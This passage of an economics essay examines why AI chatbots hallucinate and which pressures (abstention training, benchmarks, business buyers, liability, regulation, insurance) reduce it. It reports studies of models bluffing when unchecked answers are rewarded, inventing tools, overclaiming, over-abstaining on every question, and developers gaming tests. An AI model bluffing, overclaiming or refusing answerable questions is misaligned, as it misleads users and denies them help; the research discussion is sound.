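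Training a model to abstain can cut errors sharply. *TruthRL* (2025), which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, reports that hallucination fell from 43.5% to 19.4% in one case. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small version of Alibaba's Qwen cut its wrong answers to medical exam questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it replied "I don't know" to 41% of the questions. The same reward made IBM's small Granite model abstain on every question. With open-ended questions, the training failed to teach the models to abstain, because they so rarely said "I don't know" at the start that there were almost no abstentions to reward.

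*KARL* (2026) describes how a model can learn to abstain too much. Training compares several replies to the same question. Early on, many of these sets contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining often scores highest and the model learns to abstain in general. Once it stops attempting answers, training can't show which ones it would have got right. Several groups have proposed rewards that adjust to the model's ability, so this looks like an engineering problem with partial solutions. But a developer can't expect a sensible amount of caution just from copying the penalty in the scoring formula into training.

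A third approach is to estimate how likely an answer is to be right and withhold it if the estimate falls below some threshold. Good estimates help, but calibration alone isn't enough. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model giving only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated.

Checking an answer against a second answer or a second model takes more computing. Wei Xing, who predicted that users would abandon a chatbot that often abstains, also argued in 2025 that this cost would deter companies. Estimating uncertainty means generating and comparing several possible answers, and the expense adds up over millions of queries a day. Xing thought the expense was worthwhile in fields such as medicine and finance but poorly suited to cheap consumer chatbots.

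The *Nature* experiment gives a rough price for checking answers. Its runs in February 2026 cost $2,778.56 and covered 4,326 questions in five versions on four models, with two answers and a comparison each time. That is about three cents per checked question, including marking. An unchecked answer would probably have cost a third to a half as much, so the check adds roughly two cents, or about $20 a year for someone who asks 20 questions a week.

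Xing is therefore right that checking can double or triple the cost of an answer, which would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of free users. But the extra cost is small for a paying customer, and these were retail prices for hard questions that made the models reason at length. A company could also check only the risky answers. Xing's argument doesn't apply to a model that has learned in training when to abstain, since it can say "I don't know" without generating a second answer. The main drawback of that kind of fix is that the model withholds some answers it would have gotten right.

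### Whether fixes for checkable errors help with the rest

Customers mostly punish errors they can check. Poor detection would matter much less if developers' fixes for those errors also reduced the ones customers can't check. Deleting dead links won't do that, but teaching a model to recognise uncertainty might, and there is some evidence that it does.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to estimate its confidence using only mathematics, where a program can mark the answers. The model then answered very few of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, but its confidence estimates were about as informative as those of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), caution learned on short questions extended to longer writing.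 On a test of long factual answers, one model refused about 30% of requests instead of making unsupported claims, and it made fewer claims when it did answer. Transfer isn't always this good; in *CalibraRL* (2026), results varied considerably with the question sets used for training and testing.

These studies rewarded models for handling uncertainty well. Training that rewards only right answers can increase hallucination. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models to do things that needed a software tool they didn't have, such as giving the current time in a particular village. The honest response is to admit that the tool is missing. Training a model on school mathematics made it better at mathematics, but it also invented tools more often. Training it to reason before using tools raised the share of made-up tool use from 34.8% to 90.2% when it had no tools at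 all. The same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%. The researchers could reduce the problem only by making the model less useful.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a mixture of checkable and uncheckable answers. In one task, a model had to say whether a computer program was correct or buggy. If it said "buggy", it had to supply an input that made the program fail, which a checker could confirm. The model received a reward of *b* for saying "correct", without any check, and *r* for a valid demonstration of a bug. If the model finds a valid demonstration in a buggy program with probability *p*, looking for one earns an average reward of *pr*, while bluffing that the program is correct always earns *b*. Honesty therefore earns more when *pr* is greater than *b*. One of their models succeeded 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a demonstrated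 bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

Across seven settings, which also included logic puzzles and mathematics problems, no model trained above that threshold ended up bluffing nearly all the time. In six of the settings, every model did so at some lower ratio. Rewarding bug reports too heavily also backfired. When *pr* was three times *b*, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. After one model had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles, a simple test of its internal activity could still recover the right answer, so the training had changed the model's reports more than the information it held internally.

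These were small models with artificial rewards, but rewarding an unchecked "correct" resembles what happens when a user is pleased to hear that a contract is sound and never shows it to a lawyer. In that situation, checking other answers better doesn't help unless the developer also rewards honest answers more than reassurance.

Evidence from leading models suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily more honest. *K-Bench* (2026) had models carry out real requests from scientists and recorded how often they overclaimed. The rate ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments and didn't track overall quality. A GPT-5.6 model overclaimed in 9.7% and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, although their overall scores were almost the same. Competition on general ability could therefore produce much better models without making them much more honest.

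Researchers can measure carry-over only on questions whose answers they can check, so all the evidence comes from those. Success on new questions of this kind makes success on uncheckable ones more likely, but nobody has shown it directly. It seems safe to say only that rewarding a model for recognising its limits often helps beyond the questions it trained on, and that rewarding right answers alone may do harm.

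### Where a profit-seeking company stops

A company has reason to remove a false answer only if removing it costs less than leaving it in. In an invented example, a chatbot gives a billion answers a year, and 8% are false. Each false answer that a customer notices costs the company 50 cents in lost future profit. Halving the error rate costs $800,000 a year, however low the rate already is.

If customers notice one false answer in ten, each false answer costs the company five cents on average. The first halving of the error rate removes 40 million false answers and is worth $2 million. The second is worth $1 million, and the third would be worth only $500,000, so the company stops at an error rate of 2%.

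| Share of false answers noticed | Cost to the company per false answer | Halvings worth paying for | Error rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 cents | 5 | 0.25% |
| One in ten | 5 cents | 2 | 2% |
| One in a hundred | 0.5 cents | 0 | 8% |

The company's error rate stays above zero in every row, even when customers notice every error, because each halving costs the same but removes half as many errors as the one before. Real costs won't follow this pattern exactly, but the result is similar as long as the last errors are the most expensive to remove. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) likewise assumes that customers pay less and less for each further improvement in a model's quality, though it considers only a monopolist. Competition can raise the cost of a noticed error, since customers can switch to another company, but that cost would have to rise without limit to bring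 the error rate to zero.

Stopping above zero can be reasonable. If each false answer did $1 of harm on average, a company that counted all of that harm as its own loss would pay for six halvings and stop at 0.125%, because another halving would cost more than the harm it prevented. In this example, a company whose customers notice one error in ten stops too early, at 2%, which is 16 times as high.

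Large companies can spread the cost of better training over more answers, so the more people use a model, the more halvings of its error rate are worth paying for. Scale doesn't help with checks that cost money each time they run. Cheaper methods would also reduce errors, even if customers never got better at noticing them. If research cut the cost of each halving from $800,000 to $100,000, a company whose customers notice one error in ten would lower its error rate to 0.25%, the same level it would have reached at the old cost if customers had noticed every error.

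## Business buyers and public tests that find the errors users miss

Competition could reduce hallucination even if most users never notice an error, as long as some customers do and the developer serves everyone with the same model. A bank that tests a chatbot before buying it gives the developer a reason to remove errors that people at home would never have caught. This pressure can come from informed buyers, who buy according to what they find, or from a few people who find errors and tell everyone else.

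### Buyers who test before they pay

In the example of the profit-seeking company, customers noticed one false answer in ten and the company stopped at an error rate of 2%. Suppose that businesses receive 40% of its answers and notice 60% of the false ones, while consumers receive the rest and still notice 10%. Overall, customers then notice 30% of false answers, so each false answer costs the company an average of 15 cents instead of 5. It becomes worth paying to halve the error rate a third time, to 1%, and consumers get that lower rate too, although they are no better at catching errors.

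Businesses can catch more errors because they can test for them. A buyer can collect 200 questions from its own work, put them to several models and have its experts mark the answers. After the purchase, it can check a random sample of answers every month, which exposes errors that nobody suspected. A 200-question test easily separates the invented bold and cautious models, which would get about 44 and 4 answers wrong. It can't reliably separate error rates of 4% and 2%, because the difference between 8 wrong answers and 4 could easily be due to chance.

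Large companies can afford such tests. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) puts average spending on language models at about $7 million a year among the large companies surveyed. A $50,000 test would cost less than 1% of that. But many companies may not run them. The analyst firm IDC (2026) thinks most enterprises underinvest in choosing models.

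Surveys of what these buyers want mostly come from firms with a stake in the answers. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI. They had an outside vendor survey 100 executives, who were not chosen at random. Of the executives' companies, 65% preferred established suppliers where possible, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Just over half said reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI, partly because the models' greater accuracy made them easier to trust. The published findings don't mention hallucination.

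Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked organisations in 2024 why they moved to a new model. Security and safety were cited by 46%, price by 44% and performance by 42% (quoted in Willison, 2024). "Performance" could include fewer false answers, but it could also mean speed or better code.

Businesses seem able to compare models. Wang and colleagues found that 81% used or were testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. In a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers for Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, 93% said that different models suit different uses. It is less clear whether businesses can easily leave a bad model. Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising, while Clark argues in *The End of LLM Loyalty* that software tools have lowered them. Both could be right, since replacing the model behind a simple chat window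 is much easier than replacing one that runs a company's purchasing system.

Businesses spend enough on language models to influence developers. According to AI Time Journal's *How to Choose an LLM Vendor in 2026* (2026), OpenAI reports that enterprises supply more than 40% of its revenue, and Anthropic reports over 1,000 business customers that each spend more than $1 million a year, which adds up to at least $1 billion.

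But businesses spend much of this money on tasks where errors are easier to detect than a wrong treaty date. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of Anthropic's gains among businesses to coding, where errors are mostly easy to check. This revenue helps reduce other errors only if the fixes for coding errors also work on them.

### From one noticed error to public knowledge

When Volokh found that ChatGPT had invented a scandal about Jonathan Turley, other people could learn from his discovery without checking anything themselves. Sharing discoveries this way works well for falsehoods that many users receive. If each user has a 1% chance of catching a particular falsehood and 1,000 users receive it, somebody will almost certainly catch it, but if only one user receives it, the chance is 1%. Even when somebody catches an error, readers can't learn from a news story about it how often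 the model makes similar errors.

A test can find errors that users miss because the tester starts with the right answers. The user in the earlier example asks 20 questions a week, catches one false answer in ten and is comparing chatbots with error rates of 4% and 2%. After six months with each, the user will have caught about two errors from the worse chatbot and one from the better. With numbers this small, the user will catch more errors from the worse chatbot only 61% of the time, the same number from both 21% of the time, and more from the better one 18% of the time.

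Suppose a tester asks both chatbots 6,000 questions. The worse one gets about 240 wrong and the better one about 120. Luck would typically shift that gap by about 19, so the tester would almost certainly rank them correctly. The user would need about 58 years with each chatbot to catch as many errors. Once the tester publishes the result, any number of people can use it.

### How AA-Omniscience works

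Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test of this size. Its original 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed or revised any that were ambiguous or too easy. For instance, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

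Models answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

The main score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions and partly right answers count as zero. By the formula for penalties, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% sure. The invented bold model would score 46 and the cautious one 48, which makes them look almost equally good. Someone asking about a drug dose would want a heavier penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest a lighter one for a future version, partly because a model that refused every question would have scored 0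 and come fourth out of 36 at launch.

The penalty changed the ranking at the top. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of questions right and about 49% wrong, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong, for a score of 4.8. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have picked GPT-5, which gave far more false answers.

The current version of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on its leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, so readers still have to decide which measure matters to them.

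### A legal test that gives no credit for hallucinated work

A model that gets short facts right may still write an unreliable legal memo. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, created a benchmark of longer legal tasks. In an example described by LawNext, a model must review the contracts in a fictional $458 million takeover and draft a memo that satisfies 57 criteria.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 private tasks. The first release, from July 2026, had no separate check for hallucinations. Harvey then found in its studies that when legal experts chose between two otherwise thorough documents, hallucinations strongly influenced which one they preferred, and the two companies added a check. This is better evidence that expert buyers care about hallucination than the general surveys provide, although it comes from a company that sells to those buyers.

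Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how version 1.1 scores tasks. Three models judge each document against the task's criteria, typically 55 of them. Separately, one model lists statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second model tries to dismiss each finding. A task scores zero if it has even one "material" hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Otherwise, its score is the share of judges that find the document meets every criterion.

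The results in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* from early December 2026 show how much this rule matters.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark met more criteria than any other model in the top 15, so a law firm that compared models only on criteria met would have chosen one that averages more than one seriously misleading statement per task. But the check doesn't cover citations to cases and statutes, so a memo could cite an invented court case and still get full marks.

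### Whether consumers get the same model

Consumers benefit from business buyers and public tests only if the resulting improvements reach the product they use. A change in how a developer trains its main model reaches everyone who uses it. But a consumer may get a cheaper model, a setting that gives the model less time to reason, or a version without search.

A cheaper model doesn't always hallucinate more. On the original AA-Omniscience test, Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of questions right, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus. But it got fewer wrong, about 22% compared with 31%, because it abstained more. Reducing reasoning time doesn't always increase hallucination either. On the legal test, GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 15.0% at its maximum reasoning setting to 8.1% at medium. Its material hallucinations didn't rise, though there were too few at either setting for a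 precise comparison. In these cases the cheaper option mainly gave less complete help.

Consumers are less likely to benefit when businesses fix hallucination outside the shared model. Businesses can connect a model to their own documents, have staff review its work, or buy a specialised version. Astra for Law, which apparently has its own legal search index, did better than the general GPT-6.2 Astra, but that doesn't help a tenant who asks ordinary ChatGPT about a lease. A developer can also give the same model different standing instructions for different customers, so that it answers cautiously for banks and more readily for everyone else. If informed buyers can get accuracy separately, their spending no longer protects uninformed users.

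### What the tests miss

Public tests influence developers only if buyers use them, and it's unclear how many do. In the laboratory market described earlier, accuracy labels helped people choose between AI systems when bad ones weren't too common. But buyers have to find the right test and understand it. For example, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both run Harvey's benchmark, but Vals AI warns that their results aren't comparable.

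Companies advertise their hallucination rates when the rates make them look good. Harvey reports that, in a test it ran itself, 0.2% of its assistant's sentences contained hallucinations, compared with 0.7% for Claude, 1.3% for ChatGPT and 1.9% for Gemini. That is roughly 3 hallucinated sentences for Harvey and 8 for Claude. Independent researchers can check such claims, as Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) did for leading legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?*.

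Hallucination also counts for little in the rankings that get the most attention. In Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%. Guessing often doesn't raise a model's score under these weights, even though accuracy counts for twice as much. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 150 wrong, and abstains on the rest. If it guessed on 100 more with even odds, it would gain 0.5 index points for accuracy and lose about 0.7 for hallucination. But the reward for honesty is small, since cutting the hallucination rate from 30% to 10% adds only one point out of 100. A developer may find it easier to gain that point by improving the model's coding.

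Developers could also game a test by training on its questions. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions, then removed them from version 1.1, published a new sample and kept the other questions private. When version 1.1 launched, models scored almost the same on the public and private questions. That comparison came too early to detect training on the new sample, but repeating it later could expose a developer whose model had begun to score higher on the public questions. Private questions aren't perfectly safe, because the tester must send them to a developer's servers to test a closed model.

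This test tells models to be cautious, so, as with open rubrics, a model could learn to be cautious only when told to. Tests also become too easy. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for AI research, reports that models are mastering in months tests that their designers expected to last for years.

Even a test with accurate scores covers only part of what people ask. AA-Omniscience is entirely in English, draws many of its sources from English-speaking countries and requires short answers. An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score, but Grok 4 did best on health. The legal test covers long documents but has only five tasks in each area of law. A developer guided by these tests has little reason to fix errors about a small town's planning rules, or errors in Bengali.

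### A checking program on the consumer's side

A program could check answers for people who won't do it themselves. It would send each question to a second model or look for sources, then warn the user about any disagreement. Unlike a public test, it would check the answer the user received, however obscure the question. Checking an answer against a second one costs only a few cents, but a thorough check can be slow. Harvey says catching subtle hallucinations can take many minutes for work that a model wrote in seconds.

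A bigger problem is that models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

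*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are especially likely to share errors. Some shared errors are hard to explain. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

A checking model misses more of a chatbot's false answers when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 10% of questions wrong, each question has three wrong options, and the checker flags any answer that differs from its own. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would miss about 3% of the chatbot's false answers. If the checker also failed on 60% of the questions the chatbot gets wrong, and picked the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, it would miss 52%. In every 100 answers, it would then flag about 5 of the 10 false ones, along with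 4 of the 90 true ones.

That is much worse than a checker with unrelated errors, but much better than a user who catches one false answer in ten. If most customers used such a program, it would also give developers a real incentive to reduce errors. In the earlier example of a careful seller, raising the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.48 would cut the profit margin needed to keep the seller careful from 6.8 to about 1.6. But the incentive would apply mainly to errors that other models don't make, so developers would have little reason to remove the shared ones. A checker that looks up sources should catch more of these, since it doesn't rely only on what another model remembers, but it will still miss an error that the sources repeat.

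Users would also have to choose a checker, and when one reports no errors, they can't easily tell whether there were none or the checker missed them. Frequent warnings are annoying, so a lax checker might sell better. But testers could compare checkers by planting known errors in a set of answers and counting how many each caught.

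## Liability, insurance and accuracy standards

Even a customer who catches every error may choose a model that makes too many, because some of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a blogger uses one of the two invented chatbots to write about local politicians. A false answer harms the blogger half as much as a right answer helps, since corrections are embarrassing but quick. By the earlier scoring, the bold model is worth 57 to the blogger and the cautious one 49. But if each false answer also does 5 units of damage to a politician, the totals for the two people combined are −53 for the bold model and 39 for the cautious one. The blogger still prefers the bold model, and the politician has no say in the purchase.

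Patients can be harmed in the same way when their doctor relies on a chatbot, and so can litigants who pay a lawyer to look up cases that their opponent's chatbot invented. Third parties may also never see the error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered his children. If a neighbour had asked instead, the man might never have found out.

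Some customers take more care not to harm others because they worry about their reputation. Courts can also make somebody pay for the harm, or a regulator can limit how often models hallucinate.

### Who should pay when an expert relies on AI

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery. Surgery is worth *V* to the doctor, but it is the wrong choice with probability *q*. If it is wrong, the patient suffers harm *H*, which is larger than *V*, and the doctor suffers a loss *d* from regret and a damaged reputation.

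The doctor can buy advice from an AI system. With probability *p* the system works from sound information and gives the right recommendation. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss, so a hallucination can be right by luck. The doctor can check the recommendation at a cost of *k*, and the check exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. The developer can spend money to raise *p*, but the doctor can't see whether it has.

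If a doctor is liable for harm to a patient, the doctor has the right incentive to check the model's output. But the model's developer spends nothing on reliability, because it doesn't pay for the harm and the doctor won't pay extra for an improvement that nobody can see.

If the developer is liable, it invests in improving the system until the marginal cost of increasing *p* reaches *qH*/2 if the doctor doesn't check, or (1 − *m*)*qH*/2 if the doctor does. A doctor who exposes 80% of hallucinations therefore removes 80% of the developer's incentive to prevent them. The doctor also has less reason to check, because only the doctor's reputation is at stake.

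The table applies the paper's formulas to the figures in its worked example (*V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2). The net gain is the value of the surgery minus all harm and the costs of checking and investment.

| Initial chance of hallucination | Who is liable | Chance after investment | Does the doctor check? | Chance of harm to the patient | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
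| 50% | Doctor | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 37% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 30% | Doctor | 30% | Yes | 0.9% | 1.74 |
| 30% | Developer | 20% | No | 2.9% | 1.78 |
| 10% | Doctor | 10% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 10% | Developer | 2% | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

When the technology is poor, making the doctor liable works better because checking prevents most of the harm. Developer liability produces the larger net gain once the initial chance of hallucination is below about 35%, but at 30% patients are still three times as likely to be harmed as under doctor liability. The net gain is larger only because checking costs money and sometimes leads the doctor to reject good advice, and because harm is measured in the same units as everything else in the model, which a patient might reasonably object to. At 10%, even a liable doctor stops checking, so only developer liability reduces harm.

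A doctor with more reputation at stake may check the system's output even when the developer is liable, or may refuse to use the system unless it is very reliable. If the developer doesn't think that much reliability is worth paying for, it may stop trying to improve the system.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the doctor liable unless the doctor checked, in which case the developer pays. Doctors then check more, sometimes wastefully, since a doctor may check only to shift liability to the developer. The rule also fails when the system is good enough that doctors don't check, because the developer then owes nothing and stops investing. Courts would need proof that the doctor checked, and sometimes of what the check found. Splitting the damages gives each side part of the incentive, but raising one side's share lowers the other's.

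The conflict disappears if doctors can observe reliability. They would then pay more for a better system, and making doctors liable would be enough to produce both careful checking and the right investment. Public tests could therefore partly replace developer liability, to the extent that their scores predict errors in the doctor's own cases. The model has only one developer, so it can't show how liability and competition interact, and it assumes that whoever is liable always pays for the harm.

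### Limits on how often a model may hallucinate

A regulator can set a limit without waiting for anyone to sue. Lu (2025), in *Maximum Hallucination Standards for Domain-Specific Large Language Models*, models businesses that choose a general language model and adapt it for a field such as medicine. Leaving out random differences in taste, a business judges each model by

*U* = *δ* − *αP* − *θρH*

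Here *δ* is the model's general quality, *P* its price and *H* how often it hallucinates, while *α* and *θ* measure how much price and hallucination matter in that field. Awareness, *ρ*, runs from 0 for a business that ignores hallucination to 1 for one that fully accounts for it. A fully aware business would pay *θ*/*α* to reduce *H* by one unit, but a less aware one acts as if the reduction were worth only *ρθ*/*α*. Each unit of hallucination also does damage *ζ* to other people.

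The best level of hallucination is the one at which removing another unit would cost *θ*/*α* + *ζ*. This expression doesn't include buyers' awareness because, if every model in a field must hallucinate at the same level, buyers can't choose a worse one by mistake. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know how aware they are.

In a hypothetical example, keeping hallucinations to *H*% of answers costs $100/*H* per user per year, and buyers notice only a quarter of the harm from hallucinations.

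| Use | Harm to buyers per percentage point | Harm to others per percentage point | Level buyers would choose | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | $64 | $36 | 2.5% | 1% |
| Brainstorming | $4 | $0 | 10% | 5% |

If buyers of medical advice were fully aware of hallucinations, they would choose a hallucination rate of 1.25% instead of 2.5%. They still wouldn't choose 1%, because they don't bear the harm to others. A single limit of 1% for both medical advice and brainstorming would be a mistake, because in brainstorming it would cost $80 more per user than the best rate to prevent $16 of harm.

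Lu points out that a limit on the hallucination rate is more realistic than requiring every model to hallucinate equally often. A limit that reduces average hallucination helps buyers who underestimated it and people outside the market. But buyers also face higher prices or lose models they liked, so too strict a limit could do more harm than good. Lu also assumes that general quality is fixed, but a real developer could meet the limit by refusing difficult questions. A regulator would therefore have to measure right answers as well as wrong ones.

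Li and colleagues object to making accuracy the main target of regulation. They argue that a system that seems more authoritative can encourage people to trust it uncritically, and that a statement can manipulate people without being inaccurate. They want regulators also to consider how systems express uncertainty and whether they present a range of views, though they don't oppose improving accuracy. Their worry about trust is plausible, although nobody has yet shown that people check chatbots less as errors become rarer. This worry is a better reason to add other requirements than to tolerate more false answers.

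Current EU rules are much looser than Lu's proposal. According to Li and colleagues, several data protection authorities treat the accuracy principle in the EU's privacy law as a tool against hallucination. The EU's AI Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy in high-risk systems, but sets no maximum error rate.

### Who pays now

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, to the customer its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information. The business that used the chatbot bore the cost, and the case didn't involve any outside supplier. Li and colleagues note that the incident happened before ChatGPT became popular, so the chatbot may not have run on a modern language model. But a business that puts a chatbot that uses one on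 its website today would be unlikely to succeed with the same defence.

Courts have also penalised many people who submitted chatbots' inventions. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin tracks court decisions about such filings in *AI Hallucination Cases*, and had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally counts only cases where the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so his total leaves out any that nobody caught.

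Chatbots' users usually pay for hallucinations in court filings. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of US cases by LawDistrict, which sells legal documents online. In 60% of the cases, the filer had no lawyer. Recorded monetary sanctions totaled more than $1.15 million, or about $1,000 a case if that total covers the roughly 1,100 US cases documented from January 2025 to June 2026. Penalties vary widely, and some filers get only a warning. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay the other side's legal costs, up to $10,000. Where courts don't order such payments, opponents pay for the time spent looking for cases that don't exist, and taxpayers pay for the judge's time.

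These penalties resemble the doctor's liability in the model by De Chiara and colleagues. They give lawyers a strong reason to check, but developers pay nothing directly. Some courts have made the duty to check explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a new US court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools. Fines may have contributed by making lawyers check more or buy more reliable tools. But an article that Robert links to suggests that subtler errors may be replacing invented citations. In LawDistrict's analysis, 53% of errors were citations to cases that didn't exist, which anyone can catch by looking up the citation.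 Another 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, which someone can catch only by reading the case.

Defamation claims come closer to making developers pay. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. That is hard to prove when a program wrote the statement seconds after a user asked for it. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

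The activist Robby Starbuck has got further. Meta settled his lawsuit over false statements by its chatbot in 2025, and in July 2026 Google failed to have a similar suit dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Google hasn't lost the case, but it must pay to defend it. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory of actual malice, which relies on a chatbot's alleged revelations about its own maker. This evidence is open to doubt because the chatbot could have hallucinated it.

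German courts have moved faster, as Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports. In September 2026, a court in Aachen ordered Google to stop linking a doctor to a serious criminal allegation against a different man, after Google had refused to act on the doctor's complaint. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, though Google can challenge the order. The court relied on a May ruling in Munich that treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check the linked sources. Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling but then settled. In June, a Berlin court had treated such summaries as a new kind of search result, but the summary in that case had accurately repeated its sources.

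Google both develops the model and runs the search engine, so the developer bears any cost in these cases. Whether the developer pays is less clear when somebody suffers physical harm after taking a chatbot's advice. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). For now he bears the harm himself. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that in lawsuits over a mass shooting, which don't concern hallucination, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one. If US courts accept that argument, product liability won't give developers there much reason to reduce hallucination.

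### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if the victim can't show carelessness. The directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so most claims about language models will take some time to arrive.

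The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It also excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination. A wrong drug dose could therefore lead to a claim against a developer under the directive, but a misquoted air fare, a lawyer's fine or a ruined reputation could not. Victims of those harms would have to rely on other law, such as contract or defamation. The EU proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it.

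A claim about a wrong dose might still fail, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product because it contained bad advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. A developer may argue that a chatbot's false answer is also information. The victim can reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice, whereas the chatbot's software produced the advice itself, and courts will have to decide which argument is better.

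### Insurance

Insurance could give businesses a reason to choose more reliable models, although lawsuits are rare. If insurers tested models and charged more to cover the less reliable ones, a business using such a model would pay for its expected errors even in years when nobody sued.

Some insurers are avoiding the risk instead. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies using standard forms from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for them. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions. An exclusion leaves the business to pay for its chatbot's errors, which should make it more careful. But if the business can't afford it, the victim bears the loss.

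In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering specialist cover for businesses whose AI tools might perform worse than expected. For example, a policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It would not cover losses from the original 5% error rate, which was expected from the start.

### Undetected errors, disclaimers and refusals

Courts can act only on errors that somebody has found, so liability has some of the same weakness as competition. If only one in ten harmed patients in the doctor example finds out and wins compensation, the developer's incentive to invest falls to a tenth, even when it is legally liable for all the harm.

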